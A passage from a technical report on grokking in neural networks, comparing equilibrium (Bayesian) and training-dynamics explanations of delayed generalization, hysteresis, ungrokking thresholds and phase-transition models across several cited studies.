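| 20 | 490 million | 0.02% | 530 billion |

In the last row, almost all networks in both groups end the experiment with the solution they started with, whether that was memorization or the rule. Physicists call this dependence on the starting point hysteresis.

Hysteresis can turn a very sharp equilibrium switch into two widely separated thresholds. In the earlier example with N* = 1,000, each extra example shifts the free-energy difference by 6.9 nats, so the posterior switches within two examples. Suppose that at N* the barrier is 500 nats from either side, and that each extra example lowers the barrier to leaving memorization by 3.45 nats and raises the barrier to leaving the rule by the same amount. Suppose also that training can cross a barrier of 10 nats. New networks then find the rule only above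 about 1,140 examples, while networks that have already learned it lose it only below about 860 (own calculation).

### A model in which the two transitions differ

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions from dynamical ones, either of which can occur without the other. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior shifts from one solution to another as the sample grows. In a dynamical transition, a single training run moves from the neighbourhood of one solution to that of another.

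Their example is the network with pentagon and hexagon solutions. They sampled its posterior for ten random datasets at each dataset size and sorted the samples by shape. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. Their theory had predicted about 600, while the calculation earlier in this report gave 450 because it dropped the constant terms.

Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move a network from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though they trained on 1,000 examples, where the posterior already prefers the hexagon. The runs started near a square arrangement and lasted 4,500 passes, in batches of 20. Some moved from a square to the pentagon and then stopped at a variant of the pentagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pentagon and hexagon regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the move is possible but very unlikely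 at any one step. The variant has the same λ as the hexagon (8.5) but a higher loss (0.0618 against 0.0482), so it looks worse than the hexagon at any sample size, at least by the two main terms of the free energy.

Chen and colleagues still hypothesize that each dynamical transition in neural network training has a matching Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, though not necessarily the reverse. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. In their network, both kinds of transition lower the loss and raise λ.

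Grokking fits this hypothesis less easily because the estimated λ falls when a network generalizes. A matching Bayesian transition therefore requires something that favours memorization on small datasets, such as a λ_mem that grows with N or a prior that gives the rule low probability.

### Two thresholds for p = 113

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* gives the clearest sign that training can end in a different solution from the one preferred at equilibrium. Its transformers ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training examples when they started with the rule already learned, but with about 2,000 when they started from random weights. An equilibrium has only one threshold, so at least one of these dataset sizes must depend on how the networks were trained.

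The gap is less precisely measured than these figures suggest. The seven dataset sizes in the ungrokking runs increased in steps of about 25%, and only one, about 955, lies between 800 and 1,000 (own calculation). The upper figure comes from a single run. The two sweeps also shared no dataset sizes, since the first stopped at 1,494 examples and the second began at 1,500.

Variation between random seeds could therefore explain part of the gap. Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed determines which version of the rule a network learns, for example which frequencies it uses, and that some versions are more efficient. A network first trained on the full table may learn a more efficient version than one trained on only 2,000 examples. The difference wouldn't have to be large, because if the threshold is P_gen²/q, as in the simple efficiency model, a 41% larger parameter norm doubles the threshold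 (own calculation).

Random differences between seeds alone are unlikely to explain this, though, because they would sometimes favour the other start, and the network that began with the rule had the lower final training loss in every comparison. The comparison would be stronger if it added the norm penalty from weight decay to the training loss, because a network can lower its training loss by growing larger weights.

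Unfinished training contributes, since many randomly initialized networks generalized fully only after long pauses. Varma and colleagues guess that with more time, many runs stuck at middling accuracy would have reached 100%, and many that had not generalized at all would have done so at least partly. That would lower the threshold of about 2,000.

Strict hysteresis, with two stable minima, is harder to establish. These transformers used the whole training set for every update, so they had no sampling noise to move them out of a minimum. A network that leaves a plateau without such noise was probably never in a minimum. It was more likely descending slowly, although rounding errors and the large steps that AdamW sometimes takes could also have pushed it out. The ungrokking runs at intermediate dataset sizes also settled at middling accuracy, whereas two stable minima would suggest that a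 network on a reduced dataset either keeps the rule or loses it.

The lower threshold is therefore the better estimate of where the training objective begins to favor generalization, because the networks used to estimate it reached lower losses. It could still be too low if some of those networks were slowly losing the rule when training stopped. One test would be to train networks from both starting points on the same datasets, say at 1,200 and 1,600 examples, and extend the runs tenfold. If the two thresholds converged, the gap was probably due to too little training. If the gap stayed the same, that would suggest the networks were in separate valleys of the loss landscape.

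### How long networks take to generalize

Power and colleagues stopped most of their runs after 100,000 steps. To study how long generalization takes, they raised the limit to 500,000 and trained seven networks per dataset size on a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects. At around 25% to 30% of this table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40% to 50%. The time to memorize hardly changed, though it tended to fall on smaller datasets.

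At that rate, a network trained for 500,000 steps could generalize from a share of the table about 4 to 5 percentage points smaller than a network trained for 100,000 steps would need (own calculation). The measured threshold therefore depends partly on the number of training steps allowed.

Power and colleagues call the growth in time exponential as data is removed. Varma and colleagues cite the same plot for the stronger claim that it is super-exponential, so that each further percentage point of data removed multiplies the time by a larger factor. They list the reason for this as an open puzzle.

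In the 2026 fit mentioned earlier, the time to grok varies as the data fraction to the power −2.04, so doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter. Near 28% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data would raise the time by about 8% (own calculation), far less than Power and colleagues found. Kataria's *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking* reports the same exponents from 384 configurations of two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, along with an exponent of −0.27 for width.

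The fit explains 73% of the variance, or 82% with interactions between the settings, so the law could still fail at the small data fractions that matter most here. A fit to grokking times also has to exclude runs that never grokked. Close to the threshold, the slowest runs don't grok before training ends, and leaving them out makes the curve look flatter than it is.

The two results may describe different parts of a similar curve. If the time were proportional to 1/(D − 25%), where D is the percentage of the table in the training set, going from 28% to 27% would raise the time by 50%, while doubling the data from 37.5% to 75% would cut it to a quarter (own calculation). This invented law can't be tested by combining the two experiments, because they used different networks and tasks. But it shows that one curve can have both a steep rise near the threshold and an average exponent of −2.

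The interpretation of N* depends heavily on which law holds near the threshold. If the power law continued down to the smallest datasets, ten times as much training would always cut the smallest sufficient dataset to about a third, and every threshold would simply reflect the limit on training time. Under an exponential law, the threshold would also keep falling, by about 6 to 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training (own calculation). A threshold would remain under unlimited training only if the time needed to generalize became infinite at some dataset size above zero.

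Gning and Dohmatob show this in their model with one weak but reliable feature and d nuisance features. Without weight decay, the time to learn the reliable feature from N training examples is roughly proportional to N/(N − d). With d = 360, the relative times are 2 for 720 examples, 10 for 400 and 73 for 365 (own calculation). With fewer than 360 examples, the nuisance features alone can fit all the training labels, so no error is left to strengthen the reliable feature, and test accuracy ends at chance.

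This is a real threshold, and the long delay just above it does not require a ridge. When the model has some weight decay, practically every starting point leads to the same solution. A network can therefore take a very long time to generalize without being trapped, so long delays alone are weak evidence for the two-valley picture.

For the transformers with p = 113, the ungrokking runs are the best evidence that a limited number of training steps is not the whole explanation. Too few steps could explain why a network never learns the rule, but not why it loses a rule it has already learned. On the smallest datasets, the training objective must have favoured some other solution.

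### When speed decides

In *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, Song and Ye explain the delay by how fast a network memorizes and how fast it learns the rule, rather than by comparing the finished solutions. In their account, a network groks if it memorizes faster than it learns the rule, and generalizes immediately if it learns the rule faster. Their *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* describes the experiments more fully. They used small transformers of many widths, with ten seeds per setting and half of the modular division table.

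Two times were measured for each network size. The generalization time is the number of passes through the training data the network needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions. The memorization time is the number of passes it needs to reach 99% training accuracy when the answers are replaced with random labels.

Memorization time depended mainly on the fraction f of the network's storage capacity that the labels would fill. Song and Ye estimated this capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorization takes about 12 · e^(11.1f) passes. For half of the division table modulo 113, this formula gives about 22 passes for a network with a million parameters and about 260 for one with 200,000 (own calculation).

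The smallest networks failed to learn the task within the budget. Slightly larger ones generalized without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Grokking became consistent at still larger sizes, near the size where the two times were equal. The match across different primes was good but had a systematic offset.

Song and Ye extrapolated their fitted times to predict that networks of any size would fail to grok consistently for primes above about 168. They then tested p = 197 and p = 199, and at each size they tried, at least one of the ten seeds generalized without a delay. Their rule for consistent grokking is strict, since a single seed without a delay violates it, but the prediction held outside the range of the fit.

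In these experiments, networks that didn't grok had often generalized early. The speed account therefore concerns the largest datasets that produce grokking, and N* the smallest. More data slows memorization. By the fitted formula, a network with 200,000 parameters needs about 20 passes to memorize 1,000 random answers and 260 to memorize 6,328 (own calculation). Generalization gets faster with more data, so at some point the delay disappears. The experiments always used half of the table, so they did not directly test how the delay changes with dataset size.

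If a high barrier separated the two solutions, the network would keep whichever it reached first, so how quickly it reached each one could determine the final outcome as well as the delay. The measurements can't establish whether this happens. Song and Ye also acknowledge that a network may memorize some examples while it is learning the rule, which could distort the measured generalization time.

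In the distillation experiment, a student network for p = 107 learned partly from a teacher that had grokked on p = 113. This changed which solutions the student could find rather than how long it trained. Singh and colleagues put the critical threshold at about 25% of the table and say that generalization is impossible below it. Without the teacher, their networks had not generalized from 20% of the table (about 2,290 examples) after 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

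"Impossible" is too strong, because other transformers grokked on 12% to 16% of the table for p = 113, although one of them took about 18 million passes. The 25% threshold describes what Singh and colleagues' networks could do within 30,000 iterations.

The teacher may only have helped the student find a solution that training already favoured. The dataset, at 20% of the table, was well above the sizes at which transformers with p = 113 lost the rule. The teacher also did not simply supply the missing answers modulo 107. It had learned the wrong modulus, and the student copied its outputs at the position of the plus or minus sign, not at the position where the student gives its answer.

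But distillation adds a term to the loss, which changes the preferred solution as well as how training reaches it. A cleaner experiment would remove the teacher once the student had generalized and continue training on the same 20% of the data. If the student kept the rule, the earlier failure to generalize would have been a failure to find the rule.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues took a network that had grokked on p = 113 and continued training it on p = 107 without a teacher. It forgot the old task but learned the new one quickly. The loss was the ordinary one and only the starting weights had changed, so good starting weights can remove the delay by themselves.

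### Evidence for an equilibrium transition

One way to study equilibrium preference directly is to train with added noise until the initial weights no longer affect the result. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) analysed two models trained this way in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. With weight decay and a suitable amount of Gaussian noise, the distribution of the weights converges to a Bayesian posterior, so any transition in the final state is a transition in that posterior.

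In the first model, the correct output depends on a single direction in the input space. It is mostly linear along that direction, with a small cubic correction. For each hidden unit, Rubin and colleagues tracked the overlap between its weights and this direction. In the limit of large networks, the outcome depends on

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dW)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions, W the number of hidden units, σ² the noise level and σ_a² the scale of the prior on the output weights. When u is small, the overlaps of all units scatter around zero. At u ≈ 30.2, two new favoured values appear near +1 and −1, and some of the units move there while the others stay near zero. When u is larger still, every unit has specialized.

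The transition is first-order because of this jump and because both kinds of unit are present at once. Rubin and colleagues checked this with ensembles of 200 networks. For 3,000 examples, 150 input dimensions and 700 hidden units, the formula gives a transition at a noise level of σ² = 0.18 (own calculation). In the experiments, the transition occurred at about that level and became sharper as they scaled up the model.

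Since u grows as n², the same formula gives a critical dataset size. Lowering the noise level from 0.18 to 0.12 would move the transition from 3,000 examples to 2,000. Doubling the number of hidden units, with the prior scaled as in the experiments, would double the critical size (own calculation). This is good evidence that the preferred solution can change abruptly with the amount of data, with no training budget involved.

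The evidence for a switch away from memorization is much weaker. In their theory, Rubin and colleagues replaced the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. This removes the difference between training and test error, so it also rules out any solution that fits only the training examples. They report that the same feature learning occurs with finite datasets, where the difference returns. But the transition they calculated is between units that are not aligned with the correct direction and units that are. This is more like the earlier comparison between guessing and the rule than a comparison between a lookup table and the rule.

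Their second model learns modular addition with squaring units. It always trains on the full table, and the control variable is the noise level. For a modulus of 401, they calculated that the two kinds of unit coexist between noise levels of about 0.227 and 0.175, and that the error falls by about 30% over this range. They added an unusual sixth-power penalty on the weights to make the problem solvable. The result can't give a critical fraction of the table, since nothing was held out.

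The mixed state suggests another reading of the smooth logit ratio in the transformers. In a mixed state, each hidden unit is clearly of one kind or the other, but the network's output changes smoothly as more units switch. A smooth logit ratio is therefore compatible with a first-order transition, which would appear as two distinct groups among the hidden units.

Other researchers dispute that grokking is a phase transition. Bi and colleagues mention an account that compares it to the relaxation of a glass, a material that gets stuck in a disordered arrangement and moves slowly towards lower energy without crossing a single large barrier. They caution that delayed generalization and slow dynamics do not identify the type of transition. This is consistent with Gning and Dohmatob's model, in which the dynamics are slow even though there is no barrier.

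Lakkapragada tried to test the escape law, hypothesizing that the time from memorizing to generalizing depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two stages. In the first test, 168 of the 500 networks for p = 53 grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the waiting time fell as the measured difference rose, but the relationship was weak, with a low R². A second test, on 60 of the small networks that form polygons, gave a slope of the opposite sign, but the sign depended on the method used to detect transitions. Lakkapragada called the second test inconclusive.

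Even a strong correlation in the first test would have been hard to interpret. The escape law depends on the height of the ridge, not on the difference between the valleys. In the table at the start of this section, the waiting time varies by a factor of more than three million while that difference stays the same. The formula as written also predicts longer waits for larger differences, yet Lakkapragada counts a falling line, which shows the opposite, as support. The fit also omits the 332 networks that never grokked, which presumably include the slowest.

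All 500 networks trained on the same number of examples, so an equilibrium threshold that depends only on N would put them all on the same side, yet only a third generalized. The random starting weights, the choice of examples or the training limit must also have affected which ones did. According to Lakkapragada, the main tool missing for a direct test is a reliable way to estimate the free-energy barrier.
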